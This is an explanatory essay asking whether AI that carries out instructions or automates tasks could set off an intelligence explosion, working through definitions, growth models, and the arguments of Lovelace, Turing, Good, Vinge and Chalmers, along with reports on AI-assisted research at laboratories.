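# Task Automation and the Intelligence Explosion: Whether Machines That Carry Out Instructions Could Set Off Rapid Self-Improvement

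## What an intelligence explosion is and what the question asks

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could also design better machines. AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones, and these systems can help in quite different ways. In one laboratory, an AI system writes most of the code. A researcher describes the change she wants, and the system writes the program, runs it and fixes the errors. In another, an AI system decides what to try next. It picks the problem, proposes the experiment and judges whether the result deserves a larger test. Which of these systems, if either, could make AI progress speed up by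 itself?

The coding laboratory is close to what exists today. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. They treat this as a reason to ask whether an intelligence explosion could follow, not as proof that one has begun. The answer depends a good deal on what "intelligence explosion" means.

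### How laboratories improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Developing its successor involves five stages, which overlap and repeat. First, someone proposes a change to the model's design, data or training procedure. Engineers then implement the change in code. Next, researchers run experiments, often on models much smaller than the one they plan to release, to see whether the change helps and whether it is likely to still help at full size. Changes that pass go into a training run, in which the new model learns from data on a very large number of chips. This can take three months or more. Finally, researchers evaluate the model by testing what it can do and where it fails. The failures they find give them ideas for further changes.

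Most of the computing power goes to the experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to training that did not directly shape a released product. Researchers also need computing power to run finished models, including the ones that write code for them. A shortage of chips can therefore slow the work at several stages, even where AI has made coding fast and cheap.

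All this produces a more capable model and greater algorithmic efficiency, which means that a laboratory needs less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

A better AI system can feed back into this work in many ways. It might make the next training run more efficient, adjust its own trained parameters, or improve the surrounding software that gives it tools. It might also help design better chips, but new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, while a laboratory can use an improved model almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software. They use the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for one caused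 by software advances alone.

### Terms that do not imply one another

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of such feedback loops, Ord (2026) uses the term both when people still do almost all of the work and when AI does all of it, and includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the process can run through a research operation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and doesn't need a single program that rewrites its own code.

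Other writers use the term far more strictly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. Cunningham and colleagues find the usage so inconsistent that they build their analysis on a different term. The wide sense is useful here because it leaves open how much work people still do and whether progress accelerates.

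In that wide sense, recursive self-improvement **does not imply full automation** of AI research, in which machines do everything, including choosing the problems and judging the results. Anthropic in 2026 is an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal research. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Yet the Indian Express reports that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.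 The estimate is limited to "well specified tasks", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to check.

Full automation does not imply self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI systems are enough to accelerate AI progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power for training. If AI doubled a laboratory's pace once and the pace then held steady, that would not qualify, because the laboratory would have stopped accelerating.

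Full automation of research can fall short of an intelligence explosion, because progress can slow down even when no humans are holding it back. Suppose a laboratory has no human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. Its automated researchers spend six months halving the computing power that each of them needs, so the same chips can now run twice as many of them. But they have used up the easy ideas, and the next halving takes three times as much research. The doubled workforce needs nine months for it. If the pattern continues, the halving after that takes thirteen and a half months.

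If the next halving took only one and a half times as much research, it would arrive after four and a half months and the pace would rise. If it took exactly twice as much, the pace would stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same three outcomes as fizzling out, exponential growth and self-sustaining acceleration. Determining which one fits AI research requires measurement, because the definition of full automation does not settle it.

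Full automation may not be necessary either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. Progress can still sustain its own acceleration if the share left to people shrinks fast enough and automated researchers become cheap to run fast enough. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so it shows only that self-sustaining acceleration without full automation is possible in principle. That possibility still matters to anyone watching for full automation as the warning sign. METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

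Self-sustaining acceleration can run out too early to produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. AI may improve that process faster and faster, until it uses almost no computing power. Training then takes about half as much computing power as before, and the amount will not fall further until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and they think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of training more than others. Acceleration can also run out early because there is little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

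Chan and colleagues therefore treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, but they define an explosion by how much progress happens in a short time. At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. They set no exact threshold and admit that a precise test still has to be worked out.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term in a much more extreme sense, defining an intelligence explosion as occurring "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time". This is usually called a finite-time singularity, a feature of a mathematical model in which some quantity passes every finite level before a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to become infinitely capable. A model with a singularity can still describe a real process well for a while, much as an exponential curve describes the early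 growth of a population that later runs out of food.

An intelligence explosion in the looser sense **does not imply a finite-time singularity**. A rule that Ord discusses makes the difference easy to see. Let A stand for the level of an AI system on some scale, starting at 1, and suppose that each round of improvement adds the square of the current level:

A(next) = A + A²

The level goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each round takes a month, the system gains more than three-million-fold in five months, which would count as an explosion by any ordinary standard. But its level is finite at every date, however far ahead one looks. Now let the same rule work continuously, so that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next:

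dA/dt = A²

With time t in months, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at the end of the first month. With monthly rounds, the level at that moment is 2.

The gap comes entirely from the length of a round, which Ord calls the generation time. A system that improves in rounds can reach infinity by a fixed date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before then, so the rounds must shrink quickly towards zero. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that laboratories can shorten them without limit. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration and for a singularity are the same. Ord's analysis suggests that this is because, in continuous models where the rate of progress follows a power of the current level, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Tadepalli's result may therefore reflect the choice of equations more than how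 laboratories work.

A model can produce a singularity without including AI. In a 1993 study, the economist Michael Kremer modelled human population over the last million years with a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the population. His equations produce a hyperbola, a curve that also reaches infinity at a finite date. It therefore makes sense to reserve "intelligence explosion" for the compression of years of AI progress into months, and "finite-time singularity" for growth that reaches infinity in a mathematical model.

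### Why an economic speed-up is something else

Automation could also make the whole economy grow much faster, which people sometimes call a singularity too. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis". He gives the example of a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers can run emulations of scanned human brains. A company that wanted more skilled workers could then buy more computers, and Hanson concluded that the world economy would double in size roughly every few months. However, no worker in the model is smarter than the people already alive, and none invents a smarter successor.

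For Yudkowsky, the difference lies in the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. People have long reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system might be able to make the corresponding changes to itself. Low returns could lead to what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", in which each improvement yields less than the last. Returns just high enough to keep the process going could lead to an "intelligence combustion", a gradual rise in economic growth as AI takes over more work, a view he roughly attributes to Hanson. He speaks of an intelligence explosion only when returns are much higher and the system improves much faster.

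AI research could also accelerate without a similar acceleration in economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. An AI system might become extremely good at finding better training algorithms, where a computer can check the answer quickly, but remain mediocre at work whose results are slow or difficult to judge. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate with little effect on the economy, at least until the gains spilled over into other work.

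Money does connect the two, because better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data that help produce better models. In principle this loop could accelerate progress even if AI did no research, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one inside a laboratory. Holding the supply of chips constant helps when testing whether AI drives its own progress. Otherwise a laboratory that bought more chips could look as though its AI had caused the whole improvement.

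### The two laboratories again

Suppose both laboratories keep the same number of people and chips. In the coding laboratory, AI writes the code and does much of the routine work of running experiments, while people still supply the ideas and decide what the evaluations mean. To set off an intelligence explosion, faster coding would have to speed up the whole research process, and the resulting models would have to speed it up again, for long enough to compress years of progress into months. The same condition applies to the deciding laboratory, where an AI system with excellent judgement still has to wait for experiments and training runs, and may also run short of easy ideas.

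The line between the laboratories is less sharp than the example suggests, because a system that receives only a goal and works out the steps falls between them. Instruction-following AI could also cause an intelligence explosion in more than one way. A coding system might sustain the acceleration on its own, generation after generation, without ever choosing a research problem. Or it might cause the explosion indirectly, by helping people build an AI that can choose research problems and sustain the acceleration from there.

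## Executing instructions, completing tasks and doing research

Automation has three levels, defined by what a person still has to supply, regardless of how fast or clever the AI system is. In instruction execution, a person writes out every step. In task automation, a person states the result they want and the system finds the steps. In research automation, the system also chooses the problem.

Suppose a researcher at a laboratory has written a script for training a small language model. The script fixes the data, the size of the model and the length of training. An AI system that runs the script and saves the result is executing instructions. In task automation, she might instead ask the system to make the same model train 10 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy. She supplies a goal and a way to check it, and the system has to find out where the time goes and what to change. In research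 automation, the system examines what current models do badly. It might decide that their poor handling of long documents deserves three months of work, then design the experiments and judge what the results mean. The laboratory still has a broad purpose, to build better models, but nobody gives the system a particular problem with an agreed test of success.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the careers of the company's employees into similar levels. New staff carry out a task that someone else has specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Its example of a specified task is a request to fix a broken export button. The employee is told the desired result but has to find the fault, so this is a small case of task automation. The levels have no sharp boundaries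 because almost every instruction leaves something out.

How independently a machine works is a separate matter. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates the automation of research tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. A script that restarts crashed training runs could earn a 5 for that task even though it only executes instructions. Anthropic rates its own work on this scale but describes the top level more strictly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would also identify the problem itself.

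### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The idea that a machine can only follow instructions is older than the electronic computer. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed but never finished the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer controlled by punched cards. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers in *Notes by the Translator*, which she attached in 1843 to an article about the machine. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

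Lovelace thought people could give the engine a calculation without knowing the answer in advance or having worked through a similar one. "Provided we know the series of operations to be gone through," she wrote, "that is sufficient." One of her examples was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had published several calculations of some 295 coefficients that describe disturbances in it, and only 101 agreed exactly. Lovelace expected the engine to remove calculation errors and so produce values that nobody reliably had. She also set out how it could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on the ones before. The engine would use its earlier results as data for the next, following the same method however long it ran.

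Lovelace's claim implies a limit for a machine that improves machines. It could make every improvement that people know how to specify, perhaps very fast, but could go no further until people thought of more. She did expect the engine to have an "indirect and reciprocal influence on science itself", because people would see mathematics in a new light once they had to arrange it for a machine. Since that influence depends on people's thinking, it could speed up research but would not enable the machine to continue improving machines without them.

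Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave several answers to Lovelace's objection that machines can never originate anything, some much better than others. He agreed that she had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves. But the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too. This argument shows that Lovelace's objection does not prove machines can never be original, but it does not establish that any machine is.

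Turing also wrote that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency", usually because he had calculated hastily or made a wrong assumption. He expected critics to credit him rather than the machine for the surprise, and they would have a point, since a pocket calculator can surprise its owner. But he added that people tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact knows everything that follows from it, and so they see no value in working out the consequences. Just carrying out instructions can produce knowledge that nobody had. For example, a laboratory may know exactly how to test a thousand training settings and still learn which one works only by running the tests.

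Turing's strongest reply to Lovelace concerns learning. Someone who programs an ordinary calculation wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing thought this made it strange to claim that machines can only do what we know how to order them to do. He added in a footnote that Lovelace's own sentence does not contain the word "only". But she came close to it by denying that the engine had any power of anticipating "analytical relations or truths".

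Modern training fits Turing's description well. The computer executes every instruction in a training script exactly, yet the finished model can do things nobody wrote steps for. Turing saw that this might look paradoxical, since fixed rules seem to leave no room for change. He answered that learning alters only lesser, temporary rules, and suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. Every computer executes instructions at the hardware level, including one that runs an automated researcher, but that does not settle what people still have to supply.

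Turing expected programs to observe their own behaviour and modify themselves to achieve some purpose better, and he called such things "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". A machine that improves machines is therefore not necessarily bound by Lovelace's limit, because someone can order it to learn, and it may then find improvements that the person could not have specified.

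But Turing's own plan for building a learning machine kept a person in charge. The experimenter would teach a simple "child machine", see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the "judgment of the experimenter" in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help. A machine that improves machines without human help would have to supply this research judgement itself.

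Turing asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", meaning that its ideas would keep producing more ideas. He compared this to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, in which each neutron sets off others. Suppose that each idea prompts 0.8 further ideas on average. A hundred ideas from outside then lead to 80 more, then 64, and the process dies out after about 500 in all. If each idea prompts 1.2 others, the numbers keep growing, from 100 to 120 to 144 and so on. Turing admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". It also counts ideas without measuring their value, and a growing number of ideas need not speed up AI progress if each matters less than the one before.

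### Where the boundaries blur

Automated hyperparameter search is an example of executing instructions, though at first it looks like task automation. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model changes at each step. Suppose an engineer lists four learning rates, three batch sizes and five model widths, and a program trains all 60 combinations and keeps the one with the lowest error. She gets good settings without choosing them herself, but she supplied the list, the procedure and the measure of success.

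Turing gives a small example of this. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, a machine can try 51, then 52, and so on until it reaches 81. The person who asked may not know the answer, but the machine makes no decisions of its own because the method specifies every step.

The case is harder to classify when the machine learns how to search. Owen's (2024) *Automation of AI R&D*, based on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, treats hyperparameter tuning as the automation of a well-defined step. It also mentions using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to search for new neural-network designs. Task automation is the better description of such a search because no person writes the rule that leads from one candidate to the next. People still decide what kinds of design the search may consider.

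A coding agent given a one-line request can also belong to either level. "Run this script again with a different random seed" leaves the agent nothing to find out. Anthropic describes a different case, in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, and it confirmed a fix in about two hours, for work the company estimates would normally take two to three days. Nobody had told Claude where to look. In Anthropic's words, "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method".

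A system does not move up a level just because its results are impressive. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make some training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. By April 2026 the average speed-up was about 52-fold, whereas a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But someone else had still decided that this code was worth speeding up and what would count as success. Everyday requests rarely define success so clearly. For example, an agent asked to speed up training might find that a model trains 10 per cent faster on less data, and it would have to guess whether the person who asked would mind.

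The instruction "find a better training method" has the same form as a request to fix a bug. TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it* quotes an Anthropic co-founder who imagines telling a machine, "Make a better version of yourself." To obey, the machine would have to decide what "better" means, which weakness to work on, which experiments to run with limited computing power and when to give up on an idea. Turing made a similar point about logic, where the rules usually allow a very large number of next steps and the choice among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

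So an instruction can name a research goal. A chemist whose employer tells her to find a malaria drug is following an instruction too, and nobody concludes that her work contains no discoveries. **"It only follows instructions" limits who sets the goal. It does not limit how much discovery the work contains.**

Some projects lie between the two levels. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves, though the result did not transfer cleanly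 to models of the size that Anthropic releases. The agents discovered a good deal, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents did not have to ask whether the problem was worth solving and could use the score to see when they were making progress.

Finally, a machine might propose projects and carry them out while a manager only approves the results. This would usually earn a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, meaning that AI "leads" and a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, according to Mint. The rating does not measure what the manager contributes. If she approves everything, removing her would do little more than shorten the wait. But if she rejects nine results in ten because she can tell which ones will hold up in a larger model, she is doing the job of Turing's experimenter.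 One way to distinguish these cases is to ask what the laboratory would work on next if it accepted every result automatically.

Her contribution can be small in volume and still matter, because a single "no" might prevent a three-month training run based on a bad idea. Turing points out that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. By that measure, twenty yes-or-no verdicts a week amount to at most twenty bits, while the machine produces many thousands of lines of code.

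A laboratory that employs human researchers does not necessarily need them. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that a laboratory might still employ people because of regulation or because it is slow to adopt the technology.

### Two readings of "automating instructions"

"Automating instructions" can therefore mean that a machine executes steps people have given it or, more broadly, that it does whatever people ask, including research. Task automation fits only the broader meaning.

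The wide and narrow readings of "carrying out instructions" are easy to confuse. An AI system that waits for a request before it acts is carrying out instructions in the wide sense, but this doesn't show that it cannot discover anything. That conclusion would require the narrow sense, in which the system only follows known steps, and even then a search through those steps can produce an unknown result. The opposite mistake is to see a machine solve a research problem on request and conclude that merely following instructions is enough for an intelligence explosion. That machine was following instructions only in the wide sense, because the task it was given included the research.

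The two readings raise different doubts about an explosion. If the machine only executes the steps it is given, people have to keep supplying new ones, unless the earlier steps include a way of finding more. If it does whatever people ask, one broad enough request could cover many generations of improvement. The doubts are then whether the machine can do the research well and how much progress the research can yield.

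### Why a percentage of tasks depends on the list

A laboratory that wants to know how far automation has gone might list the tasks in its research and count those that AI does. The answer depends heavily on the list. Suppose that a week of research consists of coding, running experiments, reading the results and choosing the next problem, and that AI does all of the coding and all of the running. Three people could describe that same week like this:

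| How the list divides the work | Tasks AI does | All tasks | Share automated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One entry for each kind of work | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Coding split into five tasks, running into three | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Reading results split into three tasks, choosing into five | 2 | 10 | 20% |

The laboratory is the same in every row, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent could mean either that AI had taken over most of the research or that someone had rewritten the list of tasks.

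Epoch AI ran into this problem when it looked for a list of tasks to use. O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation, covers about 1,000 jobs in the United States, but its tasks are far too broad. One entry for computer scientists is to analyse problems in order to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore drew up more than sixty narrower tasks. It split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times, and it divided research judgement more finely because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it. This is a sensible way to see what remains for people to do, but it also adds entries where AI may be weakest, which lowers the percentage of tasks automated. Epoch AI acknowledges that other divisions are possible.

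Success rates have the same weakness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The same agents would score 65.5 per cent overall on a test with three checks for every coding task, but 38.5 per cent on a test with three coding tasks for every check.

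Counting hours instead of tasks helps only a little. In the example above, suppose coding used to take 20 hours a week, running experiments 12, reading results 6 and choosing problems 2. AI now does the first two, which made up 80 per cent of the old working week. But the researchers now spend all their time on the other two, so if they were surveyed about how much of their present work AI does, they would answer none. Hours are also a poor guide to importance. Owen found that high-level planning takes researchers relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity. One of his interviewees warned that automation could have a much larger or smaller effect than one would expect from the hours.

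A list of human tasks can also go out of date. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, for instance, and Epoch AI warns that they might make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that don't need a complete list of tasks. One is how researchers divide their time, and another is the capital share of research spending, roughly the part spent on things like computers rather than wages. A rising capital share might mean that machines are replacing researchers, but it could also mean that chips have become more expensive.

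## The singularity argument, premise by premise

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few sentences of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". As a list of steps, his argument looks like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
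2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and so on.
5. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an intelligence explosion.

Good leaves step 4 unstated and calls the explosion unquestionable. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing reasoning in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it cannot be better than the best machine that people can design. But it is a better designer than people are, so it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

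Good's argument rests mostly on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He starts with a machine that is better than people at everything, and points out that this includes designing machines, rather than arguing that a machine good at other things will turn out to be good at design. An AI system that runs a training script falls outside this argument, however fast it is, because it doesn't surpass anyone at designing machines. Good was well aware of the difference, and in a line in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he gives the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination. An ultraintelligent machine would have all of these advantages, and Good says in his abstract that designing one will require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both.

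Good's definition also requires more than his argument needs. A machine that wrote poetry badly could still set off the process if it surpassed people at designing machines. The machine doesn't have to be wilful either. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so he could imagine a machine that did as people asked and still caused an explosion. More recent versions of the argument keep his starting point but state it more narrowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, begins with "AI that can accelerate research", so it too assumes the crucial ability in its first step.

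### Automation as a symptom

The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people's old ways of understanding the world stop working. One symptom he expected to see beforehand was "automation replacing higher- and higher-level jobs". He wrote that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design had already freed people from most low-level drudgery, so the truly productive work was passing to a smaller and more elite group.

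Vinge treats this automation as a sign that the singularity is approaching. In his account, superhuman intelligence causes the runaway by working on still more intelligent successors. Without such intelligence, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

Vinge also imagined a world in which the singularity never arrives. If a single neuron does far more computing than most people believe, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a human brain. In this scenario, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the design work needed to support further hardware improvements". People would have some very powerful hardware but be unable to improve it further. Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

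Both of Vinge's futures contain a lot of automation, but they differ in whether machines take over the design work that further progress depends on. This is close to the question of what instruction-following AI could do. But Vinge assumes that automating design takes a machine roughly as capable as a human brain. He doesn't consider a program that designs chips or training methods very well but is poor at everything else, although he mentions chess programs that could already beat almost everyone.

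He thinks speed alone would not make up for a missing ability. He asks whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Chalmers likewise doesn't count greater speed as greater intelligence, but he later says that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any human. The two examples are compatible because the physicists could already do the research, so making them faster would produce more of it. A faster script-runner is more like the dog, which could not do the research at any speed.

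Vinge also thought simple tools could lead to superhuman intelligence through what he called intelligence amplification, in which computers and networks make people more capable. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time, and that amplification might be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI. A coding assistant could contribute in the same way while its users supply the ideas, but the system undergoing runaway improvement would then include those users.

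### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

Chalmers divides the argument more finely than Good, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

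1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" within decades. Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, because people or machines may not want to build the next system.

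The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because parents cannot get cleverer children by reproducing better. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since copying a human brain more accurately would not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because if a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, people could probably improve the algorithm or train for longer to get a more intelligent one.

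Chalmers bases the step from AI+ to AI++ on a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer and can therefore design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, 49 rounds are enough.

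But suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, a possibility Chalmers raises. Starting from 100, the levels are 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and they never rise above about 121.4. Every machine in this sequence designs a machine better than itself, as in Good's step 4, but there is no explosion. So Good's argument also needs a claim about the size of the improvements.

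The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers on these grounds. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, that he had defined each new system as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out shrinking gains. That answers the formal objection, but Chalmers still has to show that such a system will exist each time. He accepted that his argument may largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

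Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to produce a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The limits of the human brain may also reduce the gains. A defender can reply that AI design differs from teaching in these respects. That may well be true, but it is a claim about AI design that does not follow from Good's definition.

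### What a system with a fixed method lacks

Suppose a laboratory tunes every new model with the same hyperparameter search program, which tries a fixed list of 60 combinations. Chalmers's extendible-method premise can hold, because the laboratory may be able to extend the method, perhaps by adding more settings to the list. But the proportionality premise fails, because better models don't make the program better at designing models. The winning model may train faster and make fewer errors, but the program will still try the same 60 combinations next time. The writer Ted Chiang makes a related objection using compilers, the programs that translate code into a form computers can run.

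McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs only a small extension to get from AI to AI+, and that extendibility plays no role after that. He expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better methods of their own. A program with a fixed list of methods cannot do this. A learning machine of the kind Turing imagined would not have this limit.

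The fixed-method program also falls far short of "AI" in Chalmers's sense, so his first premise doesn't apply to it. But he allows that the process could in principle start with a system far below human-level intelligence, if that system could produce a significantly better one, which could do the same in turn. He finds it unclear whether any such system could exist.

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence and is closer to today's coding systems. It requires a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more. It also requires that some capacity people care about rise along with it. His example is programming ability. If better programmers can always create better programmers, programming ability will explode, and certain reasoning abilities may explode with it.

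This would let a machine with one narrow skill start the process. But Chalmers doubted that people would reach human-level AI by writing its program directly, and laboratories now train their models instead. Code is only one part of that work. A model that programs twice as well as its predecessor can produce a successor that doubles that ability again only if better code is enough, and the successor might depend more on experiments, data or chips. Chalmers also warns that even if programming ability did explode, the ability to solve scientific problems might not grow with it.

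He also briefly considers an AI that carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He expects such systems to be limited, and writes that "any intelligence explosion involving them will be correspondingly limited". He doesn't say how limited, and he is discussing safety there rather than growth. An AI that follows requests could still make discoveries, so the limit would have to come from abilities the designers left out.

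### Four further premises

"AI executes tasks" is therefore a long way from "AI will cause an intelligence explosion". To get from one to the other, a singularity argument needs at least four more premises:

1. The tasks include those that set the pace of AI progress.
2. Each gain makes the system better at those tasks.
3. The gain is large enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next one.
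4. This continues for many rounds.

The list is a reconstruction from Good, Vinge, Chalmers and their critics, none of whom sets it out in this form. Good's definition covers the choice of tasks, because a machine that surpasses people at everything also surpasses them at the tasks that set the pace. Vinge's scenario without a singularity shows what happens if machines do many other tasks but not those. Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity links each gain to the next, and his case of shrinking gains shows why the size of each improvement matters. He also notes that the process only has to continue for enough rounds to reach the level in question.

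A coding system could fail at any of these points. It might write all of a laboratory's code while slow experiments still limit progress. It might speed up the experiments but produce a successor that is more polite to customers and no better at research. The successor might be 10 per cent better at research while the next improvement is 30 per cent harder to find. Or the system might improve for three rounds and then stop.

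The rounds also have to be short, since forty-nine rounds of five years each would take 245 years. Chalmers separately assumes that systems beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain, which would provide the necessary speed.

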